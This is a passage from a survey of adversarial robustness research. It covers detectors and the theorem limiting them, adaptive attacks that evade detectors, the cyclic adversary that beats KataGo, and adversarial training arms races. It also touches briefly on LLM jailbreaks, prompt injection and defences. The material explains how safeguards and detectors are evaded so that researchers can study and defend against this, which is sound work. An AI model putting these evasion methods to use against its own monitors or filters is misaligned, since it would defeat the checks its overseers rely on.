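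Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers gave a false positive rate and the share of attacks missed, but not a robust accuracy. For these, Tramèr added up all the ways to fail:

robust error ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on ordinary inputs

This can count the same input twice, so the detectors' results may imply even more than the survey credits them with.

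One of the clearest cases is a CIFAR-10 detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. Their results implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, counting refusals of altered pictures as successes. Spread evenly, a change of that size moves each colour value by about 13 steps out of 255. If so, by the theorem, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, must exist. The best known classifier in 2021, by Rebuffi and colleagues, reached 30% at that distance.

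The table shows this case and six detectors described in earlier sections.

| Detector | Pictures | Budget | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse and colleagues | Digits | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | Digits | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
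| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The exceptions were detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is true of most of the 12, but the classifier implied by Yu and colleagues' detector reached 7%, against 5% for the best known classifier. Classifiers have since improved, to 73.7% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so some of the smaller gaps may have closed.

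The figures are high mainly because most of the papers tested only static attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they held for every attack within the budget. Many of the inventors may not have meant to make such a broad claim.

Adaptive attacks can also be too weak to give a reliable figure. In 2021 Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector on handwritten digits against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker could therefore usually turn a 3 into a real 8, which no detector can recognize as an attack. Yet the detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 4, its failures added up to 44% (20% false positives, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors). That implies 56% robust accuracy, whereas the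 best classifier reached 10% at a distance of 2.

#### Certified results

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, or certificate, that no change within the budget can fool the model on a given input. Their certified figures are therefore guaranteed to be correct, and they match the theorem closely. Zhang and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255. By the converse theorem, this implies that a slow detector exists with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues later certified a fast detector with 37% at that distance. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

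This evidence is only two pairs of figures, and certified accuracy is usually lower than true robust accuracy because a certificate can fail on inputs that are safe. Tramèr adds that the theorem is less informative here, because a slow certified classifier would not be surprising. With unlimited time, one could check every input within the perturbation budget.

### What the factor of two is worth

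Doubling the distance can make a large difference, even though the title of Tramèr's paper calls detection "nearly" as hard as classification. Tramèr's survey reports that the best L2 classifier for CIFAR-10 kept 66% accuracy at a distance of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2, so its accuracy at 1.7 must have been between 10% and 30%. The converse theorem turns this classifier into a detector with 66% robust accuracy at 1.7, so the option to refuse would at least double the robust accuracy at that distance.

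A detector like this would need the slow search, or a certified classifier in its place, and would give the right answer on only 66% of ordinary pictures. Still, it means that detection is easier than classification by a useful margin. The theorem rules out detectors that are nearly perfect at a given distance when classifiers fail at even half that distance, unless slow classifiers can be much better than any built so far.

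The theorem also covers only detectors that judge each input separately, not tests on whole batches. It needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and many realistic attacks don't have one. For example, an adversarial patch is a small square with any content that an attacker can place anywhere in a picture. Adding one patch in the top left corner is a small change, and so is adding one in the bottom right. But a picture with both differs from the original by more than one small patch, and the smallest single patch that covers both changes fills the whole picture. Step 2 of Tramèr's construction could therefore arrive at a picture with two patches, for which a detector of single patches offers no guarantee. Rewording a harmful request is also hard to describe as a distance.

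### The record against adaptive attacks

The theorem does not say that any particular detector fails. The evidence for that comes from researchers who attacked detectors directly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
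- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector or its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the classifier and the detector, including all their parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse against a zero-knowledge attacker, who should be easy to stop, than their inventors had reported. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack in this test, which was stronger than those in many of the original tests. Against perfect-knowledge attackers, five detectors added no robustness and three added only a little. The other two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

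A detector that catches nearly all zero-knowledge attacks can still fail completely against an attacker who knows how it works. Grosse and colleagues built a detector by retraining the classifier with an extra label for attacks. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks and labelled half of the rest correctly. A perfect-knowledge attacker succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger (an average L2 distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05). A similar detector by Gong and colleagues, which uses a separate network, caught 98% of zero-knowledge attacks and also failed every time against a perfect-knowledge attacker. On CIFAR-10, these detectors did poorly even against zero-knowledge attackers, refusing 40% of legitimate pictures in order to catch 70% of attacks.

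Adaptive attacks on detectors generally add the detector's suspicion score to the quantity that the attack's search minimizes. Most detectors compute their score with smooth functions, often another neural network, so gradients guide this search just as they guide the original one. The static attacks had left traces, such as unusual activations or odd statistics, because their search did not penalize such traces. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the traces came from the attacks of the time and were not a necessary property of adversarial examples.

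They also found that the exact form of the combined objective matters a lot, and that the most obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, especially if the detector's inventor ran the attack and had little reason to keep trying.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in 2020, when they circumvented thirteen defences whose inventors had all attempted adaptive attacks. They chose these defences as illustrations, and only some were detectors, so the result can't be used to estimate how many published detectors would fail. But it shows that an adaptive test in the original paper is not enough to establish that a defence works. Tramèr's theorem offers an independent check, because researchers can use it to spot an implausible result before anyone has found the attack that breaks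 the detector.

### A large change that keeps the label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors on an unusual attack. Most attackers look for a small change that alters the label. Borji's attack looks for a large, clearly visible change that keeps it:

d(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

Here f(x′) is the network's label for the altered picture, and ε is now the smallest change allowed instead of the largest. On CIFAR-10, photographs turned into coloured noise while the network kept giving the original label with almost 100% confidence. In a pilot study, five people recognized 85% of the unaltered pictures and 8% of those with the largest changes, though the second figure comes from only 12 judgements.

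The label still matches the original photograph, so under Tramèr's definition the network has made no error. But a network that confidently labels coloured noise "frog" is classifying an input far outside its training region, which is when a detector should refuse. The attack succeeded every time, even against an adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack.

Borji set each detector's threshold to refuse 5% of ordinary pictures. Softmax confidence and the energy score flagged none of the altered pictures, which is unsurprising, since the attack is designed to make the network confident. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training data, flagged all of the altered pictures but only 70% of photographs of house numbers.

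This success depended on the attacker ignoring the detector. When Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The pictures remained just as heavily altered, and the network still assigned the original label in at least 99% of cases. With too much weight on evading the detector, that figure fell to between 11% and 16%, but a wide range of smaller weights both evaded the detector and preserved the label.

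Borji then fitted a second Mahalanobis detector on different data, which the attack had not used, and its detection rate was also 0%. So the attacker needed to know only that the detector measured distances between features, not its exact parameters. Versions of the detector that used other layers, or a separate covariance matrix for each label, also failed against an attack adapted to them. One version at first seemed to withstand the attack because Borji had set its threshold on the same data used to fit the detector, but its true false positive rate was 77%.

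Some detectors failed even when the attack was not adapted to evade them. A nearest-neighbour detector flagged none of the original altered pictures. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43% to 50% of them.

### Attackers who know less

Defenders reply that few real attackers have perfect knowledge. A company can keep its classifier and detector private, limit the number of queries and block users who trigger alarms. Under these conditions, a detector that fails against a perfect-knowledge attacker may still stop most attacks.

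There is some evidence that detecting an attack is easier than classifying it correctly. The retrained digit classifier caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who did not know about it, and Borji's Mahalanobis detector caught every attack until the attacker took it into account. Borji's attack also depends heavily on access to the network. When Borji altered CIFAR-10 pictures using one network and tested them on another, the second network kept the original label in 23% or 50% of cases, depending on the pair. For larger photographs from ImageNet, the figure was about 10% and fell to zero for the largest changes. An attacker using a substitute network would therefore usually fail.

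Other attacks transfer much better. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker trained a substitute on separate data, attacked it, and used the results against the real system. They report that this also broke the detectors. Borji's results with a second detector suggest that keeping a detector's parameters secret gives little protection if the attacker has the classifier and can guess the type of detector. Many companies build on models with public weights, so attackers may often be in this position.

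How much a detector helps also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose it has a 98% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. If the first alarm closes the attacker's account for good, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. If the attacker can keep trying with new accounts, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 35 attempts. The attacker may also learn from each refusal, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

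The reply therefore supports using detectors as one layer of protection, provided that the defender can limit attackers' access and attempts. It doesn't show that detectors offer a level of security that robust classifiers can't, because secrecy and query limits also make classifiers harder to attack.

### When many answers are right

Tramèr's theorem is about classification, where each input has one correct label. A request to a language model usually has many good answers, and this changes the relationship between detecting an attack and dealing with it. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies both kinds of task. It lets an attacker change an input by any amount but limits the attacker's computing time and data.

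In their setup, a trainer publishes a model, and an attacker studies it and sends back a batch of inputs. Under defence by detection, the defender either raises an alarm or lets the published model's answers stand. Under defence by mitigation, the defender can also compute new answers, using fresh data that the attacker has not seen. Both defences must raise alarms only rarely on ordinary inputs, and most of the answers must be right whenever there is no alarm.

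For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A defence by detection already counts as a defence by mitigation whose new answers are the published model's own. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender runs the mitigation, compares its answers with the published model's, and raises an alarm if they differ on too many inputs.

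Suppose the published model and the mitigation are each wrong on at most 2% of inputs in ordinary batches. Their answers then differ on at most 4%, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever they differ on more than 4% without disturbing ordinary users. Now suppose an attacker sends a batch on which the model is wrong on more than 7% of inputs, and the alarm does not go off. The mitigation's answers differ from the model's on at most 4% of inputs, so the mitigation must be wrong on more than 3%, which its guarantee makes unlikely.

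This construction is fast, unlike Tramèr's. But it is weaker evidence about whether detection is as hard as correct classification, because a defence by mitigation can also raise an alarm instead of answering. It shows that a defender who can already refuse to answer can't defend any more classification tasks by also computing better answers.

#### A task where detection is impossible

Comparing the mitigation's output with the published model's does not reliably detect mistakes in generative tasks, because two different outputs can both be right. Two correct translations of a sentence, for example, can differ in every word. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation works but detection is provably impossible, assuming certain cryptographic tools exist.

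Each input in this task has a difficulty level k and comes with a proof that whoever made it had k different digital signatures. Nobody can forge the signatures, so training examples are the only source of them. A correct answer to an input at level k must contain a proof of at least k + √k signatures, which is 110 at level 100 and 10,100 at level 10,000. A model trained on K examples can therefore answer inputs only up to a level of about K.

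Every correct answer is also a valid input at a higher level. The attacker gives the model an easy input and feeds each answer back in as the next input. For K = 10,000, it takes about 200 rounds to reach a level the model can't answer. The attacker then encrypts the input at that level, using a method that lets a computer work on data without reading it. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted the same way. The defender can't see the level of an encrypted input, so an alarm that went off for the attack would go off just as often for encrypted ordinary inputs.

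Mitigation works because the attacker can only slightly exceed the published model's level. After receiving the input, the defender collects a number of fresh examples proportional to √K (on the order of 100 here) and adds their signatures to those from training. The defender can then answer the attacker's question without ever finding out whether it was an attack.

In this task, finding a right answer is easier than detecting the attack, the opposite of what supporters of refusal expect. This proves that detection can be the harder problem, but not that it is in practice, because the task is highly artificial and nobody has shown that translation or conversation has the same structure.

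#### The October 2026 version

In October 2026 Gluch and Goldwasser, now with Struss as a third author, released a heavily revised version under a new title. It deals mainly with how much more computing power one side needs to beat the other. For classification tasks that a computer can learn, they prove that at least one of the following is true:

- Some attacker produces inputs that fool every defender with much less computing power, and those defenders can't tell the inputs from ordinary ones.
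- Some defender withstands every attacker with much less computing power, either by answering mostly correctly or by flagging the attacks at a different rate from ordinary inputs.

"Much less" means roughly the square root. If the weaker side's program has a million logic gates, the stronger side's needs about a trillion, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which one side picks an attacking program and the other a defending program, each with about N gates. A theorem of John von Neumann shows that each side has a best way of choosing at random among its programs, and the value of the game determines whether the attacker's random mixture or the defender's wins. A mixture of about N programs comes close to the best, and since each program has about N gates, the mixture needs about N² gates in total. The proof does not show which side wins for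 a particular task, such as recognizing photographs. It is also not known whether the winner in classification needs the square of the loser's computing power.

The new version keeps the separation for generative tasks and gives two examples of it. One is the task with signatures. In the other, higher levels require more steps of a computation that can't be sped up much by running parts of it in parallel. A model has to stop computing when training ends, but a defender who continues for a while after seeing the attacker's input can answer it. Neither half of the classification result holds for this second task, because no attacker of the relevant size fools every defender, but a defender who has to fix the model in advance is never safe.

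The new version also keeps the equivalence for classification, but as a short argument in the overview of the proofs instead of a formal lemma. The argument now uses a weaker definition of detection, which requires only that the defender flag attacks and ordinary inputs at sufficiently different rates. A detector that flagged 45% of attacks and 30% of ordinary inputs could qualify, although it would probably be too inaccurate to be useful. The 2025 version described its defence by detection as essentially equivalent to the PQ learning of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues. The new version instead lists the differences: PQ learners see the test inputs before choosing what to refuse, limit refusals of ordinary inputs, and face attackers with unlimited computing power.

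## Does adversarial training end the arms race?

A model trained on known attacks may still fail against new ones. An attacker can search for what the training missed, and the defender can then train on that too. Advertisers and ad blockers are already in such a cycle. According to *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The cycle ends only if the defender develops a model for which searching for new attacks fails or takes more effort than it is worth.

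*AutoDojo* (2026) automates the attacker's side of the arms race for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. If a defender retrains a detector on the injections AutoDojo produces, AutoDojo runs the same search again against the new detector. The defences that did best against it restrict the sources from which an agent may take the inputs for its actions, instead of looking for malicious text.

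### Why moving second helps

Suppose a defender can choose between two defences and an attacker between two attacks. The table gives the attacker's success rate for each combination.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence A | 10% | 70% |
| Defence B | 50% | 10% |

If the defender moves first, the attacker picks whichever attack works better against the chosen defence. Defence A then fails 70% of the time and defence B 50%, so the defender should choose B. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender would pick the matching defence and either attack would succeed only 10% of the time. Moving second therefore raises the attacker's success rate by 40 percentage points. In practice the attacker usually moves second, because a company has to release a model before outsiders can attack it.

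Retraining against the latest attack doesn't help for long in this example. The defender trains against attack A, so the attacker switches to attack B. The defender then retrains against B, the attacker goes back to A, and the cycle repeats forever.

The defender can do better by choosing between the defences at random. With defence A 40% of the time and defence B 60%, attack A succeeds in 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34% of cases, and attack B in 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%. Even an attacker who knows these odds can't exceed 34%, compared with 50% against the best fixed defence. But this works only if the attacker can't find out which defence is in use before choosing an attack. If the defender draws again for each attempt, an attacker who can try five times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Randomising also doesn't help against a third attack that beats both defences.

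A single model that resists both attacks would be better still, since the attacker would gain nothing by switching between them. The defender may get such a model by training on both attacks, or because protection against one carries over to the other.

### Training against several kinds of change

In some tasks, no model can resist two kinds of attack at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved this for a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Each weak feature is mostly noise but correlates slightly with the label.

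Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.04 can hardly affect the strong feature but can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the sum by 400 and usually reverses its sign.

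An L1 budget limits the total size of the changes. With an L1 budget of 2, an attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack and fails against the L1 attack, and a classifier that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, the same error as always giving one label. They found nearly the same conflict between L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts of a picture.

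Tramèr and Boneh point out that this task is much simpler than real data, and the conflict was milder on real pictures. They trained networks on the most damaging of several kinds of attack for each picture. These networks usually had 5–10% additional error compared with networks trained against one kind alone. Handwritten digits were an exception. A network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks seemed to resist all three, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. It had partly learned to mask its gradients. Some of the other results may also be too favourable, because *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points.

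A network that resists each kind of change separately may fail against a mixture. Tramèr and Boneh found that a small rotation combined with a little L∞ noise could do more damage than either one at its maximum allowed size. Mixing L1 and L∞ changes gave the attacker no advantage of this kind on CIFAR-10.

Progress since then has been modest. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training against several threats, new training objectives, larger networks and combinations of networks, and concludes that the gains remain limited. It adds that larger networks and combinations of networks need too much computing power for most practical uses.

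### Attacks absent from training

Defenders can't train on attacks that nobody has thought of yet. To measure how much protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks, Kang and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on six attacks absent from their training. Four were new: adversarial fog, adversarial snow, a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise, and changes to a picture's compressed JPEG version. The other two were L1 changes and elastic warping. For each attack, they searched for the most harmful version, such as the worst direction and brightness for the snowflakes. Light snow chosen this way did more damage than heavy random snowfall.

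Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy that networks achieved by training on that attack. A score of 100 means the network matches that best accuracy without having trained on the attack. The table shows some results for 100 ImageNet categories, with training budgets in brightness steps.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Score, L∞ attacks | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
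| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some protection carries over, since L∞ training with a budget of 4 tripled the score on unforeseen attacks. But a larger budget improved the score on L∞ attacks while lowering it on the others, so the networks were specialising in the attack they trained on. Someone who looked only at the L∞ scores would choose a budget of 16, although a budget of 4 gives more protection against new attacks and loses less accuracy. Kang and colleagues conclude that these defences offer little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems slightly too harsh as a description of the average score, but the average overstates security because a real attacker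 would use the attack that works best.

### The attack that beat a superhuman Go program

Go seems well suited to ending the arms race. The best programs are far stronger than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well against a worst-case opponent doesn't conflict with playing well in general. The programs also learn by playing against themselves, which is a kind of adversarial training. In theory, an idealised version of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

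In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

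The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed too and won under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, with only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. The team then patched KataGo so it could pass only when passing couldn't affect the result.

Repeating the attack on the patched KataGo produced an adversary with a completely different strategy. Players in Go capture stones by surrounding them, and this "cyclic" adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring, which KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe. The adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo playing without search.

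Searching further ahead helped KataGo surprisingly little. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the patched version still lost 95.7% of games. At ten million visits, the unpatched version lost 72%.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Human experts have also learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

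### Three defences for KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this weakness.

The first defense was adversarial training on chosen positions. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but retrained adversaries soon beat it again. One used a new "gift" attack with no ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data. The team then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the updated program too.

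The second defence repeated the whole cycle nine times. In each round, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on. It also beat the earlier adversaries, but the final defender still lost to new ones.

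The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, while a transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so the change tested whether the local patterns caused the weakness. The new program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals, but cyclic attacks worked on it as well. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

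The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each defended program. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
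| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost always lost when the defender searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original adversary nearly always beat an undefended KataGo that searched the same number. But searching 512 positions is already enough for superhuman play, and no defence made KataGo as hard to trick as a human player.

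All the adversaries in the nine rounds captured rings, which differed in size, position and what was inside them. People hardly notice these differences, and once they know the trick they can defend against any version. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, so this is also a failure of extrapolation. Rings are rare in self-play and come in a vast number of variations, so training against nine adversaries could cover only a few.

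#### Later work on games

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat an ordinary convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. This suggests that network design matters more than the test of a pure transformer had indicated. But the adversary had not trained against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that retrained adversaries could beat a program that never lost to the original one.

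Tseng and colleagues also suggested training methods that use a population of opponents, which might discover strategies like the cyclic attack by themselves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods for training competing agents in the fighting game Street Fighter. Most of the agents were harder to exploit than one trained with an ordinary single-player method, but an attacker trained against them eventually won more than half its games against the agents from every method. This shows that training against many opponents is not enough by itself, though the results in Go could still be better.

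### Why a fixed budget is more stable

Adversarial training on images has held up much better within its perturbation budget. Since 2017, better attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of PGD-trained models on CIFAR-10 by only about two percentage points, while many other defences of the time failed completely.

The obvious explanation is that training and testing use the same limit on the changes, so an attacker who stays within it can't introduce a new kind of change. A comparison of adversarial training with purification in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) supports this. Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Adversarially trained networks did better against different attacks within the same L∞ limit, but they did poorly against kinds of change absent from their training, where purification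 did better.

But a closed threat model can't be the whole explanation, because the rules of Go also fix exactly what an attacker may do. The defender also needs a good way to find the worst attacks. With pictures, a few gradient steps usually find a nearly worst-case change, so training can use a fresh attack on every picture in every batch. In Go, finding one new strategy can take hundreds of days on a single graphics processor, so the defender in the nine rounds met only a handful of strategies. The digit network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on three kinds of change also had a closed threat model, but it failed because gradient methods did not find the worst attacks.

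Language models lack both advantages. In 2025 Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that these models have made the field's problems harder to define and solve. Attackers may write any prompt, there is no precise definition of a harmful answer, and gradients are less useful for text than for pictures. People still found better attacks by hand than automated methods did. Rando and colleagues also consider the problem of small changes to pictures largely unsolved after a decade, so stability within a budget does not mean the problem is solved.

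Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images in one respect. A language model only has to avoid certain behaviour, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. So far, this difference has not been enough to stop jailbreaks. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences for language models.

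Training can still make such attacks much less likely to succeed. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains one language model to attack and another to defend, so that both improve. For one of the two defenders tested, the success rates of three established attack methods fell from 45–62% to 7–25%, and the trained attacker's success rate fell from 56% to 11%. The established methods ran directly against the new defender, which is a better test than replaying old prompts, but they were general methods, not designed to beat this kind of training.

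### How attack and defence scale

More computing power helps both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on who gains more from it. In Go, the answer depends on what we count. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation.

If we count the defender's whole training, however, the ninth adversary used only 26% as much computation as the defender, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. The defender's total presumably includes the original training that made KataGo superhuman. An attacker doesn't need to repeat that, because learning a narrow strategy that exploits one weakness takes far less training than learning to play Go well.

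The defender can also search more during a game. The separately trained adversary won over 60% of games against 256 visits after about 500 days of computing on one V100, a graphics processor from 2017. Overcoming a search of 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computing, so the attacker's computing rose roughly in proportion to the defender's search. However, the attacker only has to train once, while the defender has to do the extra search in every game, including those against ordinary opponents.

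In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied how robustness changes with model size and computation, mainly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without training for robustness, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust but more computation overall. Attacks succeeded steadily more often as attackers used more computation.

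For all the models in that study, additional computing power helped the attacker more than the defender. The trend across model sizes suggested that this might reverse for sufficiently large models. That conclusion extrapolates beyond the models tested and assumes that attackers don't find more efficient methods.

When an attacker can change an image only within a fixed limit, the scaling formula from Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that more computing power for training would greatly narrow the attacker's options, but the amount required would be enormous.

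### Retraining quickly

A defender who can't prevent every new attack may be able to limit how long each one works. Much research on resisting several attacks assumes that the defender knows them all before training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead studies a defender who keeps updating the same model as new kinds of attack appear. The paper describes adversarial training as the easiest defence to adapt, because the defender only has to add the new attack to the training procedure.

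Peng, Michael and colleagues tested a faster version of adversarial training for language models in *Rapid Response* (2024). When the defender sees a new jailbreak, a language model writes many similar ones, and the defender trains on these. The best method trained a filter for incoming prompts on them. Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of a separate set of less similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 15.

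Defenders can make an attack unprofitable by responding quickly. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and each success is worth $10. The attacker needs 1,000 successes to break even. If the defender notices the attack and fixes the vulnerability after 100 successes, the attacker loses $9,000.

The same approach is much less useful when a single successful attack is a disaster, as in Christiano's definition of a catastrophe. The approach also requires the defender to notice the attack. A fraudster's failed attempts may leave evidence, but someone who gets dangerous information from a chatbot has no reason to report it.

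### What real attackers do

In most research on adversarial examples, researchers attack their own or each other's models. In 2019 Yuan and colleagues studied a real case, in which underground advertisers altered explicit images to get past automatic filters. People could easily see the distortions and noise, but the advertisers didn't need to hide them as long as the images passed the filter and still appealed to customers. This kind of attack motivated PQ learning.

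Companies have often given these attacks little priority. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite the survey in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) and argue that most companies are right not to build robust models, because attacks are usually too rare, or too easy to stop by other means, to justify the cost.

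Their argument starts from a simple comparison. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is then worth having if

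cₐ · p · (A − z) > cₙ · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the harm avoided from attacks, and the right side is the harm from additional ordinary errors. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition becomes z < A · p. With a 95% accurate model and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The result depends heavily on how much damage an attack does. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the robust model in this example is worth having even if it loses up to 48 points. Raff and colleagues recognise that fraud can cause such unequal losses, since a customer approved for a loan by mistake may repay it but a criminal will move the money abroad. They also estimate that robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times the ordinary amount of computation, far more than Bartoldson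 and colleagues' estimate of nine times.

Raff and colleagues base much of their case on the view that attackers have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan could probably alter the patient's record instead, and malware authors can disguise a program with standard tools. Attackers also do worse without full knowledge of the model. In one realistic test that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% with full access.

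A company can also make attacks harder without changing the model much, by requiring a credit card to open an account, adding hand-written rules, or retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of decisions by hand to estimate how common attacks are. If a company checks 3,000 decisions and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of its inputs, provided the checkers would recognise one.

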